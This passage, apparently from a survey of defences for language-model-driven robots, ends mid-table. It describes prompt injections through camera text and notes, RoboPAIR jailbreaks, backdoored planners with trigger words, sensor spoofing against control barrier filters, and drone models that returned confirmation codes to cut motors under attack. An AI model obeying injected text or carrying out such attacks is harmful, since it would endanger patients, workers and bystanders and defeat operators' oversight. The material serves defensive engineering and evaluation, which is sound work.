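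Suppose the operator phones the ward and confirms that Station 101 is closed. The operator creates version 2 of the mission with Station 103 as the destination, checks it and signs it. The system marks version 1 as superseded, so nobody can use it again. The notice hasn't changed and the planner proposes the same route, but the gate now accepts it because the destination matches the mission and comes from the operator. The safety gate still has to approve the movement.

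Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing forged and genuine updates in pairs like this, because a gate that refused every change would get a perfect score on a test containing only attacks. Their published results don't include separate figures for such pairs.

The gate doesn't prevent delay. If the planner keeps relying on a forged notice and proposing Station 103, the gate will keep blocking that destination and the medicine will stay on the robot until somebody intervenes.

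### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls the planner and every unauthenticated input still can't get an unauthorised action past the gate, except with negligible probability. The main result bounds the attacker's chance of success:

$$P(\text{bypass}) \le P(\text{forged signature}) + P(\text{hash collision}).$$

A hash collision means finding two different missions with the same fingerprint. With modern cryptography, both terms are tiny.

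The proof assumes that the gate's code correctly decides whether an action belongs to the mission, so the bound doesn't cover programming errors in that code. It also assumes that attackers don't have the signing keys, that the clock is right, and that the list of completed missions can't return to an earlier state after a crash. Every command to the motors must also pass through the gate.

Two more assumptions are harder to satisfy on a robot. The normalised record must describe what the action will physically do, so a parsing bug that gives two different commands the same record could cause the gate to approve the wrong one. The robot's estimate of its own state must also be correct. If the robot locates itself at Station 101 when it is at Station 103, the gate may approve the handover. An attacker who swapped the two stations on the map could redirect the medicine without altering the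 signature, so the gate still depends on the map and sensor checks.

### Testing the gate on two planners

The live test used two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each trial gave the planner a mission and an injected observation, such as camera text, an audio transcript or a printed note. The injected text was written to change the destination, object, area, tools or numerical limits, or to look like an authorised update. Each of the six kinds of attack had ten trials with fixed templates and ten in which a second copy of the model revised the text after receiving the planner's response.

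| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed templates | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed templates | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

Across the 240 trials, the planners followed 109 injected deviations, and the gate rejected all of them. Claude accepted a substitute object in 17 of 20 trials, and these made up most of its 23 deviations. A designer who tested only changes of destination would have seen Claude fail once in 20 trials and might have judged it fairly safe.

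The perfect rejection rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because a trial counted as a deviation only if the planner's action changed a protected mission field, and the gate is designed to reject such actions. Only a bug in the code or a gap in the mission could have produced a lower rate. The trials do show that the normaliser handled real model output well enough for the comparison to work. They don't cover every kind of attack, because neither planner ever followed an instruction to use a forbidden tool.

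A separate test used eleven unauthorised and seven legitimate actions that the researchers wrote by hand. A safety gate alone let all eleven unauthorised actions through because the researchers had chosen them to be physically safe. Adding AuthGuard-R blocked all eleven and none of the legitimate actions. But a gate that wrongly rejected a tenth of legitimate actions would still accept all seven almost half the time. The other 131 live trials could have provided better evidence wherever the planner ignored the attack and continued its task, but the researchers didn't report whether the gate accepted those actions.

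The prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python that check symbolic actions. Chepuri and Srivastava haven't yet connected it to ROS 2 or a robot simulator, so it is unclear how it would handle long plans, changing surroundings or actions that fail halfway. They give formulas for the gate's delay but no measurements.

### Missions that allow too much or too little

During the Claude tests, the gate accepted an action that it should have stopped. The researchers had meant the mission to allow the robot to return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but they left that condition out, so the gate correctly enforced the policy as written. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The paper doesn't specify whether this action is one of the 109.

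The system's designers made that mistake, and a busy nurse or warehouse worker will make more like it. Signing for "any station on this floor" saves time if a station closes, but it also lets someone use a forged closure notice to send the medicine to any of those stations. It is safer to sign for one corridor, but a cleaning trolley blocking it would hold up the delivery.

Overly narrow rules can stop software agents from completing ordinary tasks. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) compared its own hand-written permission rules with those of Progent, a system in which a language model writes the rules for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, agents completed 78% of ordinary tasks under the hand-written rules and 68% under Progent. Progent's rules often allowed only values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

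A mission could instead list a few specific alternatives in advance. The operator might sign a mission that names Station 101, with Station 103 as the alternative if the hospital's own facilities system reports Station 101 closed. The robot could then adapt to the closure without following instructions written on a piece of paper.

### Operators who approve without reading

A signature shows that somebody approved a mission, but they may not have read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied approval with 80 volunteers in four groups of 20, each of which saw a different approval screen. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six forbidden requests from office-software agents. Many of the forbidden requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier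 it had filled that file with data the user had said not to share.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

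More information clearly helped, but the additional benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference from the full log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, so a real operator who sees an attack once a year will probably be less alert.

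For the hospital robot, a good approval screen might show that the change would send P1 to Station 103 instead of Station 101, and that the only reason for the change is a printed notice. A screen that showed only "Approve updated route?" would encourage people to approve without thinking.

Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't remove the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who wrote standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved most of the actions they should have refused. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The share of overreach the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than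 among people who were asked to approve each action separately.

People also turn off approval prompts that appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about software agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some cases involved both). Signing once per mission should cause less fatigue than approving every movement, but one careless signature then authorises the whole mission.

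The confirmation also has to reach a person. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested a server that answered dangerous commands with a warning and a one-time code, and acted only if the sender repeated the command with the code. This stopped forged codes and accidental commands, and the fixed limits on altitude, speed and area held every time. But the sender was the language model, and some models under attack returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. AuthGuard-R doesn't have this weakness as long as the planner can't reach the signing key, for example because the key is on the operator's own device.

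Some values can be checked without asking a person. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and accepts an untrusted value if it matches an expectation formed from trusted sources. The component that forms the expectation never sees the untrusted value, and ordinary code compares the two, so persuasive wording can't influence either step. On one benchmark with the model Qwen3.8-27B, this system completed 86.2% of tasks and no attack succeeded, while the CaMeL-based system of Foerster and colleagues completed 18.5%. The hospital robot could ask the facilities system where deliveries for Station 101 should go, without passing on the notice, and compare the answer with the notice. If the expectation were a list of stations instead of one, an attacker could choose any station on the list.

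### Tying permission to one exact motion

AuthGuard-R authorises an action such as "carry P1 to Station 101", and other software then works out the motion. This does not cover cases where someone substitutes a different motion after approval, or where the operator withdraws permission while the robot is moving. These cases matter more for heavy machines. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses them for a 30-tonne excavator that digs up soil, swings round and dumps it at an approved site.

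Once the software has generated a motion and checked it, a gateway issues a lease that can be used once. The lease contains hashes of the action, the exact motion, the mission and the machine's current state. Just before the excavator moves, the gateway compares these with what it is about to execute and checks that the permission is still valid. Hydraulic joints drift a little while the machine waits, so the gateway allows a small difference between the measured joint angles $u$ and the start of the approved motion $u_{\mathcal{T}}(0)$:

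$$\max_j |u_j - u_{\mathcal{T},j}(0)| \le \rho.$$

The tolerance $\rho$ was between 5.5 and 6.6 degrees. During the motion, the system checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission is still valid and that the joints are close to the approved path. If either check fails, it plans a stop, and the excavator needs a new lease to continue.

The researchers first sent 552 attacks from 23 families to gateways with different checks.

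| Check | Unauthorised motions started |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical feasibility only | 504 |
| Mission limits and physical feasibility | 240 |
| Full check at approval, only the token rechecked before moving | 120 |
| Full check at approval and again before moving | 0 |

The physical check did not change this count. The other 48 attacks could not count as unauthorised motions under any gateway. Repeating the full check just before the motion closed the last gap, and the gateway still accepted all 120 legitimate requests. A version that required exactly the same machine state rejected 24 of those requests because of harmless drift. Each attack family contributed 24 variants and every total in the table is a multiple of 24, so the families probably succeeded or failed as a whole, which makes the evidence closer to 23 different attacks than to 552.

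In a simulation with soil in the bucket, the researchers closed the dump site at different moments after the excavator started. They compared the planned stop, which curls the bucket back to hold the load, with freezing the target position.

| Response to closing the site | Most soil dumped there, closed before dumping | Most soil dumped there, closed during dumping | Longest time to settle from a swing | Peak swing torque, share of limit |
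|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze the target position | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 102% |
| Planned stop | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 74% |

Freezing kept slightly more soil in the bucket but made the machine swing back by up to 25 degrees. The planned stop almost eliminated the swing back, but the excavator could turn another 33 degrees before stopping. The area around the machine is therefore not immediately safe when permission is withdrawn.

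The simulation also paused the excavator while the software calculated the stop, which typically took 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep moving during that time, so it might spill more soil than the table shows. All the experiments were in simulation, and those with a loaded bucket used scripted proposals. In a separate test with commands from two small Qwen models, the gateway blocked every unauthorised command and accepted every legitimate one. A simpler check of mission limits and physical feasibility did the same, so the lease is useful mainly when something changes after approval.

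This approach suits a machine that repeats a few long movements. The hospital robot may have to change its path every few seconds as people walk past, and each new path would need a new lease. In the excavator study, working out the tolerance alone took a median of 0.7 seconds per movement. For a robot in a corridor, it may be more practical to authorise a destination and an area and leave the exact path to the safety checks.

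### Passing on part of a permission

Larger systems may need one program to give another some of its authority. A hospital scheduler with permission to open a ward door ten times in the next hour might let the delivery robot open it once in the next five minutes. AGENTCAP, the permission system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built for software agents, handles this with signed tokens. If a parent token covers action $a$ on resource $r$, with call budget $b$, expiry time $e$ and remaining delegation depth $d$, the child token must satisfy

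$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\le b,\quad e'\le e,\quad d'<d.$$

The robot can't extend the permission or use it on a different door. The permission's depth falls each time a program passes it on, which limits how many times programs can do so. Before each call, a gateway verifies the chain of signatures back to the original permission.

On AgentDojo, the whole system cut the share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Some of the attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o used fields that the rules had left unprotected, a gap similar to the missing battery condition in AuthGuard-R. There is less evidence on delegation. In separate scenarios, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse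 it in an unrelated session.

All these tests used software agents, whose calls usually finish quickly. A single call to a robot can start a movement that lasts for minutes, and neither a limit on calls nor an expiry time checked only at the start would interrupt it. A delegated permission to move would therefore also need checks during the movement, as on the excavator.

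## Safety checks and separate processes at the controller

A valid mission doesn't make every movement safe. A hospital robot with signed permission to go to Station 101 may find a patient lying in the corridor, and the mission record doesn't cover that. A safety gate can deal with such cases by checking the whole plan against safety rules before the robot starts, or by correcting each command as the robot moves. Both methods depend on the planner's software being unable to reach the motors except through the gate.

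### Turning safety rules into logic for the current scene

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is too vague for a program to check, and a fixed list of forbidden actions can't cover every situation in a building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate general rules into specific ones and ordinary code to enforce them.

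The designer writes the general rules in advance. The tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, a language model that the design treats as trusted receives these rules, a list of the robot's commands, and a map of the regions and objects in the scene. It doesn't receive the operator's request, so a hostile request can't argue it out of a rule. It then writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If the map shows a person in region 3, one constraint might be

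$$\phi^{(1)} = \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 3}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". The system joins the constraints into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$.

Ordinary code converts this formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The code then runs the plan through the automaton one action at a time. Suppose the plan visits regions 1, 3 and 2 in that order. The automaton is still in an accepting state after the first action, but the second action moves it to a rejecting state that it can't leave, so the plan fails.

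Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as a repair that keeps as much of the plan as the constraints allow. But the algorithm in their paper either approves the whole plan or replaces it with the safety formula, so one bad step in a ten-step plan would cause the nine good steps to be discarded too.

They also prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the planner proposed. But the proof doesn't show that the constraints themselves are right. If the trusted model fails to account for the person in region 3, the robot can drive there and still satisfy every constraint.

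### RoboGuard under adaptive attack

The 2025 tests used GPT-4o as both the planner and the trusted model. All the attacks came through the operator's text. The researchers wrote 70 prompts covering seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, and ran each in three simulated environments. The attack success rate is the share of these 210 trials in which the attacker obtained the harmful behaviour. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, which rewrites a request repeatedly until it works.

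| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's responses | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with the scene map visible | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with the constraints visible | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with both visible | – | 5.2% |

The paper's headline figure of "below 3%" excludes the last two rows. Still, 5.2% is a large improvement on 92.3%, and the robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

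Much of this protection comes from the trusted model's reasoning. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% of the time when it did not. The rate rose to 25.7% when the model skipped the reasoning and its output was also made more random.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, retested RoboGuard with the same model. Four of 70 attacks (5.7%) succeeded, and seven of 70 (10%) succeeded when the attacker could see the system's internal decisions. Both rates are higher than the original ones, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful task among legitimate ones. RoboGuard let nine of the attacks through and handled only 16 of the instructions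 correctly, mainly because it accepts or rejects an instruction as a whole.

Every harmful plan that passed in the retest traced back to a wrong constraint. In one case, the trusted model's constraint prohibited the robot from switching an oven off, when the danger was leaving it on. In another, the constraint required a carbon monoxide detector to end up on a closet shelf, which was what the attacker wanted. The second case is odd because RoboGuard's trusted model shouldn't receive the request. The retest may have given it more information than the original design allows.

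Taheri and colleagues propose their own system, RuleGraph, which splits an instruction into parts and drops the harmful ones. It then checks candidate plans against each rule separately and again as it combines the rules. The model that judges a plan is not given the planner's justification for it. No attack succeeded against RuleGraph, and it handled 81 of the 97 long instructions correctly. But all its judgements come from language models, so it lacks the guarantee a fixed rule provides.

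None of these attackers could alter the scene map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. In one of their demonstrations, an operator told the robot to find a person and collide with them, and RoboGuard set no constraint against the collision until the map contained a person. An attacker who kept people out of the map would therefore prevent that constraint. If the map's labels can include words from signs, hostile text on a sign could also reach the trusted model.

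### A planner with a hidden backdoor

A gate on the plan must also handle a planner that someone has tampered with. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Binghamton University in *MuTRAP*. Robot developers often leave a general language model unchanged on a server and train only a small add-on that adapts it to their robot's tasks. The attacker in this study supplies the add-on's training data or has access to the training process, but can't touch the robot or the main model.

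The researchers planted backdoors for two trigger words in each of seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as fully successful if the plan contained every harmful step the attacker had chosen. When the request contained a trigger, success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Without a trigger, the models scored at least 99.4% on the measure of harmless behaviour.

In a household simulator with no triggers present, the average success rate on six ordinary tasks was slightly higher after the attack than before it for all five models tested. But the change varied a lot between tasks. With Llama 2, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

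To stop this attack, the gate has to check the plan itself. Isolating the perception module wouldn't work, because the trigger arrives in the operator's request and the harmful behaviour is already in the planner. A filter for hostile wording wouldn't help much either, since a trigger can be a meaningless word.

### Language models as safety judges

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, uses a second language model to judge whether a plan is malicious, regardless of what produced it. This is difficult because harm can be spread over many steps. For example, a robot might pour cleaning fluid into a cup, do several unrelated jobs, and then serve coffee in the same cup.

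PROTEA first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the scene description. It then judges the safety of one action at a time, and after each safe action another model call updates a record of the scene. For example, when the robot reaches for a cup, the record should show what the cup contains.

Altaweel and colleagues tested six models as judges on household plans, some with harmful behaviour inserted. They compared PROTEA with a simple version that read the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught.

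| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method caught no more attacks and raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged harmless actions that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. The method helped the other three models, which had missed 21% to 49% of the harmful plans when they read each plan whole.

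A deployed robot would encounter far fewer harmful plans than the test contained, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and the scene record is correct. The experiments didn't include attacks on either one. The harmful plans were normal plans with steps inserted, not the output of a backdoored planner.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent false information. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, for example in dams and water-treatment plants. The guidance was published by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency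 (CISA). It describes language models as typical of business systems, whereas the levels closer to the machinery typically use smaller predictive models.

This advice is meant for operators of critical infrastructure and isn't a regulation for delivery robots, but the same reasoning applies to them. PROTEA clearly goes against it. RoboGuard is a borderline case because a program enforces the constraints but a language model decides what they are. A cautious designer could let a language-model judge stop the robot, but never let it approve anything a fixed check has rejected.

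### Correcting a command as little as possible

A control barrier function makes the safety decision with a formula and needs no language model. It starts from a model of how the machine moves,

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the machine's state, such as its position, and $u$ is the command. The term $f$ describes what the machine would do without a command, and $g$ describes the command's effect. The designer then chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. A command is acceptable if

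$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. The machine may therefore approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge $h$ may not fall further. A machine that starts in the safe set stays there, provided the model and the measured state are right and the motors can always carry out an acceptable command.

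Many commands may satisfy the inequality. The filter chooses the one closest to the command the planner's software requested:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{plan}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above.}$$

The filter solves a quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation problem that a small computer can usually solve fast enough for a control loop. If the requested command is already acceptable, the filter leaves it unchanged.

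Suppose a drone flies straight towards a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away. If its distance is $d$ and its approach speed is $v$, then $h = d - 2$ and $h$ falls at the rate $v$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, where the gain of 0.5 is per second, the inequality becomes

$$-v \ge -0.5\,(d-2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le 0.5\,(d-2).$$

At 5 metres the drone may approach at up to 1.5 m/s. The filter passes a request for 1 m/s unchanged and cuts a request for 4 m/s to 1.5 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 3 metres and to zero at 2 metres. The filter applies the same limits whether the request came from a sensible plan, a planted sign or a backdoor.

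### The same filter with a false distance

Now suppose the drone is still 5 metres from the wall, but a spoofed sensor reports 15. The filter permits

$$0.5 \times (15 - 2) = 6.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

At that speed the drone would cross the 2-metre line in less than half a second and hit the wall in about 0.8 seconds. If the false reading always adds 10 metres, the filter slows the drone as it approaches but still permits 4 m/s at impact. The reported distance satisfies the inequality throughout.

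Detecting the false reading quickly may not be enough either. The example assumes the drone can change speed instantly. A real drone that brakes at 5 m/s² (an invented figure) needs 4.2 metres to stop from 6.5 m/s. If it began braking 5 metres from the wall, it would stop only 0.8 metres short of it, so a practical filter must also include speed in $h$.

The filter therefore needs an estimate of the drone's state that the attacker doesn't control. If the checks on sensor reports guarantee that an undetected error is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the designer can subtract it:

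$$v \le 0.5\,(d - \varepsilon - 2).$$

An allowance of 1 metre lowers the speed limit at a reported distance of 5 metres from 1.5 to 1 m/s. Allowing for a 10-metre error would keep the drone 12 metres from every wall, which would make it useless indoors. With two independent distance sensors, the filter could instead use the shorter reading. An attacker who controlled one sensor could make the drone slow down or stop, but couldn't make it fly faster than the other sensor's reading allows.

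### SAGE-LLM and actions with an uncertain direction

A language model often names a manoeuvre without giving an exact direction. *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts barrier functions to such commands for a simulated drone that chases another drone among obstacles. Each manoeuvre is represented as a cone of directions around the intended one. In the paper's examples, the drone may deviate by up to 10 degrees when tracking precisely and up to 60 degrees in an emergency evasion.

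The check looks for the most dangerous direction in the cone $\mathcal{V}_k$:

$$h_{\text{fuzzy}}(x) = \min_{v \in \mathcal{V}_k}\ \min_{j}\big(\lVert p(x,v) - o_j\rVert - r_j\big) - d_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $p(x,v)$ is the drone's predicted position if it flies in direction $v$, and obstacle $j$ is a sphere with centre $o_j$ and radius $r_j$. If the result is at least zero, even the worst direction leaves a clearance of at least $d_{\text{safe}}$.

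In SAGE-LLM, a controller trained by reinforcement learning flies the drone if the manoeuvre passes the check. If it fails, a second controller takes over to avoid the obstacle, rather than the system making the small correction described above. A language model drives this second controller, so the design relies on a language model specifically when the drone is in danger.

Zhao and colleagues call the check provable, but the conditions in the main paper don't establish this. Their argument covers a cone by mixing several basic directions, each with its own safety function and safe command. Mixing also pairs one direction's command with another direction's safety function, and none of the stated conditions limits the effect of these pairings.

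In the main test, with five obstacles, SAGE-LLM caught its target in 90% of runs, and 99.73% of time steps were safe. The safest of the four comparison methods caught the target in 64% of runs. But 8% of SAGE-LLM's runs included at least one dangerous step, so the check evidently reduced danger without eliminating it.

A further test removed the barrier check, the system that retrieves flying advice for the language models, or both.

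| Barrier check | Retrieved advice | Target caught | Runs without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 45% |
| No | No | 50% | 60% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been only 20 runs per row, and a difference of five points could come from a single run. But with retrieved advice, the check raised the share of runs without danger from 45% to 85%. Without the check, the advice seems to have made the drone more dangerous, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to more aggressive manoeuvres. None of these tests involved false sensor data.

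### Separate processes and ROS 2 permissions

The planner's software can bypass even a perfect safety gate if it can write to the motors directly. The simplest precaution is to run the planner, the safety gate and the controller as separate processes, whose memory the operating system keeps apart. An attacker who takes over the planner's process then can't change the speed limit stored in the gate's memory. The designer also needs to give only the controller access to the motor hardware and run the planner's process without administrator rights.

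The processes still have to exchange messages. In ROS 2 they usually publish them on named topics, and by default any program that can join the robot's network can publish on any topic. That is how Dorzhiev's fabricated laser scans got in. When a developer switches on ROS 2's security features and enforces them, each process needs a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may publish or read. A delivery robot could use these permissions:

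| Process | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Scene descriptions | Camera and laser data |
| Planner's software | Proposed actions | Operator requests, scene descriptions |
| Safety gate | Approved commands | Proposed actions, laser and wheel data |
| Controller | Motor status | Approved commands |

A compromised planner could flood the gate with proposals but couldn't publish an approved command. The gate reads laser data directly from the sensor, so a compromised perception module couldn't change the distances the gate uses.

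These permissions apply to topics, not to the content of messages, so ROS 2 would deliver a dangerous speed from any sender with permission to publish it. Program components loaded into the same process share its permissions and memory. Running the planner and the gate in one process to save time would therefore remove the separation between them.

### A restricted command interface for drones

Many drones already have some hardware isolation, because the autopilot runs on its own circuit board. It receives commands through MAVLink, a standard protocol for drones. Message signing is optional in MAVLink, so an autopilot that doesn't use it may accept commands from anyone who can reach its port.

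The server that Ramos Silva and Burke tested sits between the language model and the autopilot. The model can request 98 functions but can't send MAVLink messages itself. For each request, the server checks who sent it, whether the sender has permission, and how dangerous the command is. It also checks the command against numerical limits, the permitted flying area and the drone's current state. If the checking code itself fails, the server blocks the command.

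The server enforces its own flight boundary because changing a setting can switch off the autopilot's. If the drone's data is missing or out of date, the server still accepts commands to land, hold position or return, but rejects take-off and new destinations.

In 110 simulated trials, eleven language models received an order to fly 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted area. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server blocked the attempt in the other 62, so the drone never left the area. Only those 62 trials test the server, and they all repeat much the same order. They show that the boundary check works reliably, but they don't cover false GPS positions, which could let a drone fly out of the area while its reported position stayed inside.

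The checks were fast, taking a median of 0.12 milliseconds over 80,551 requests and no more than 0.21 milliseconds in 95% of them. Writing the log entry added about a millisecond. A typical request from a model took 211 milliseconds in total with one autopilot and 377 with the other.

Ramos Silva and Burke also report mistakes in their own system. The command for cutting the motors required a confirmation code, but the emergency-stop command had a mode that cut them without one, a gap they have since closed. Their code also confused heights above sea level, above the take-off point and below it. Five times, this turned an order to fly 20 metres above the take-off point into an order to fly underground.

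A battery check could have failed silently. According to the software library's documentation, the battery level was a fraction, such as 0.77 for a battery at 77%, but with one autopilot the library returned 77. A rule to return home below 0.25 would never have taken effect, so the server now converts the value. Fixed code still needs testing on real hardware, using the units that hardware reports.

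An attacker may also bypass the server. Before the researchers secured their network, one of their simulated autopilots accepted commands from the open internet. They also found that their container software could leave ports open despite the computer's firewall. They discovered this only by scanning from outside. Checking the server's code alone would have missed it. The server passed all 29 hostile test cases, but its designers wrote the cases.

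### The HACMS aircraft and a verified microkernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps processes separate by controlling their access to memory and hardware. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, and one serious bug can let a compromised process take over all the others. A microkernel is much smaller because it runs most functions, such as file systems and device drivers, in separate processes.

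The microkernel seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires, and later proofs covered the separation between processes. A process can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants that specific right.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The aircraft included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved existing software into separate compartments on top of seL4 so they didn't have to verify all of that software.

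Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who worked on the system, described the final helicopter test in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). During a flight in Arizona in February 2017, hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the helicopter's mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

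The helicopter had no language model, but a robot that uses one could have the same arrangement. The large, unverified code of the perception module and the planner could run in a Linux compartment. The safety gate and the controller would have compartments of their own, and the planner would have a single channel to the gate. An attacker who fully controlled the Linux compartment could then send the gate any proposal but couldn't rewrite the gate or reach the motors.

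The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor need separate restrictions, or a compromised camera card could bypass the kernel. seL4 controls which components may send a message but doesn't check whether the message is true. If the Linux compartment supplies the gate's only distance reading, an attacker there can report 15 metres instead of 5 through a channel the designer allowed. The gate therefore needs its own connection to a distance sensor, with the sensor's driver outside that compartment.

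## What the robot does when a check fails

A gate that blocks a dangerous command leaves the robot without a next action, and a check that rejects a sensor report leaves the planner with incomplete information about the world. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), an alarm without a timely response helps diagnose a failure but doesn't count as protection.

If the system has rejected a measurement, it can keep the last accepted value or estimate the missing one. For example, if the delivery robot rejects an impossible battery reading, it could keep using the last good figure of 40%, or estimate that ten minutes of driving have probably reduced the charge to 37%. If the system has rejected a plan, it can try to repair the plan. When a plan breaks a rule, the drone planner in *PEACE* (2026) either abandons the mission or requests a new plan from the language model, with a limit on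 further attempts. The robot can also ask a person, hand over to a fallback controller (a simple controller with no language model), or stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

A parcel robot that stops in a corridor is usually harmless, but it may block a fire exit or hold a lift door open. A heavy machine such as the excavator needs a planned stop because freezing makes it swing back.

A drone in flight has no single safe way to stop. If a quadcopter cuts its motors at 20 metres, it falls for about two seconds and hits the ground at roughly 70 km/h. Hovering is safer, though a fixed-wing drone can't do it, but it drains the battery and needs a position estimate, which may be what failed the check. Returning home also needs a position estimate, and landing needs clear ground below.

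Ramos Silva and Burke set the order of these choices in advance. During a managed mission, their drone server orders a return home when the battery falls to 25% and a landing at 10%, without consulting a language model. Leaving the permitted area also triggers a return. If the radio link fails, the autopilot's rules apply. The autopilot also stores the flight plan, so the drone kept flying when the researchers killed the client program during a simulated survey. These rules suit ordinary faults, but a false GPS position could still trigger the return home and then misdirect it.

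### Old data and a fallback scheduler in a drone swarm

Homaei and colleagues measured how many data packets each mission lost under different responses in their simulated swarm of data-collecting drones. When a report failed a check, the system replaced the rejected values with those from the last report it had accepted.

| Attacker and response | Attacker got the exact schedule | Packets lost, relative to a clean mission | Rounds under fallback |
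|---|---|---|---|
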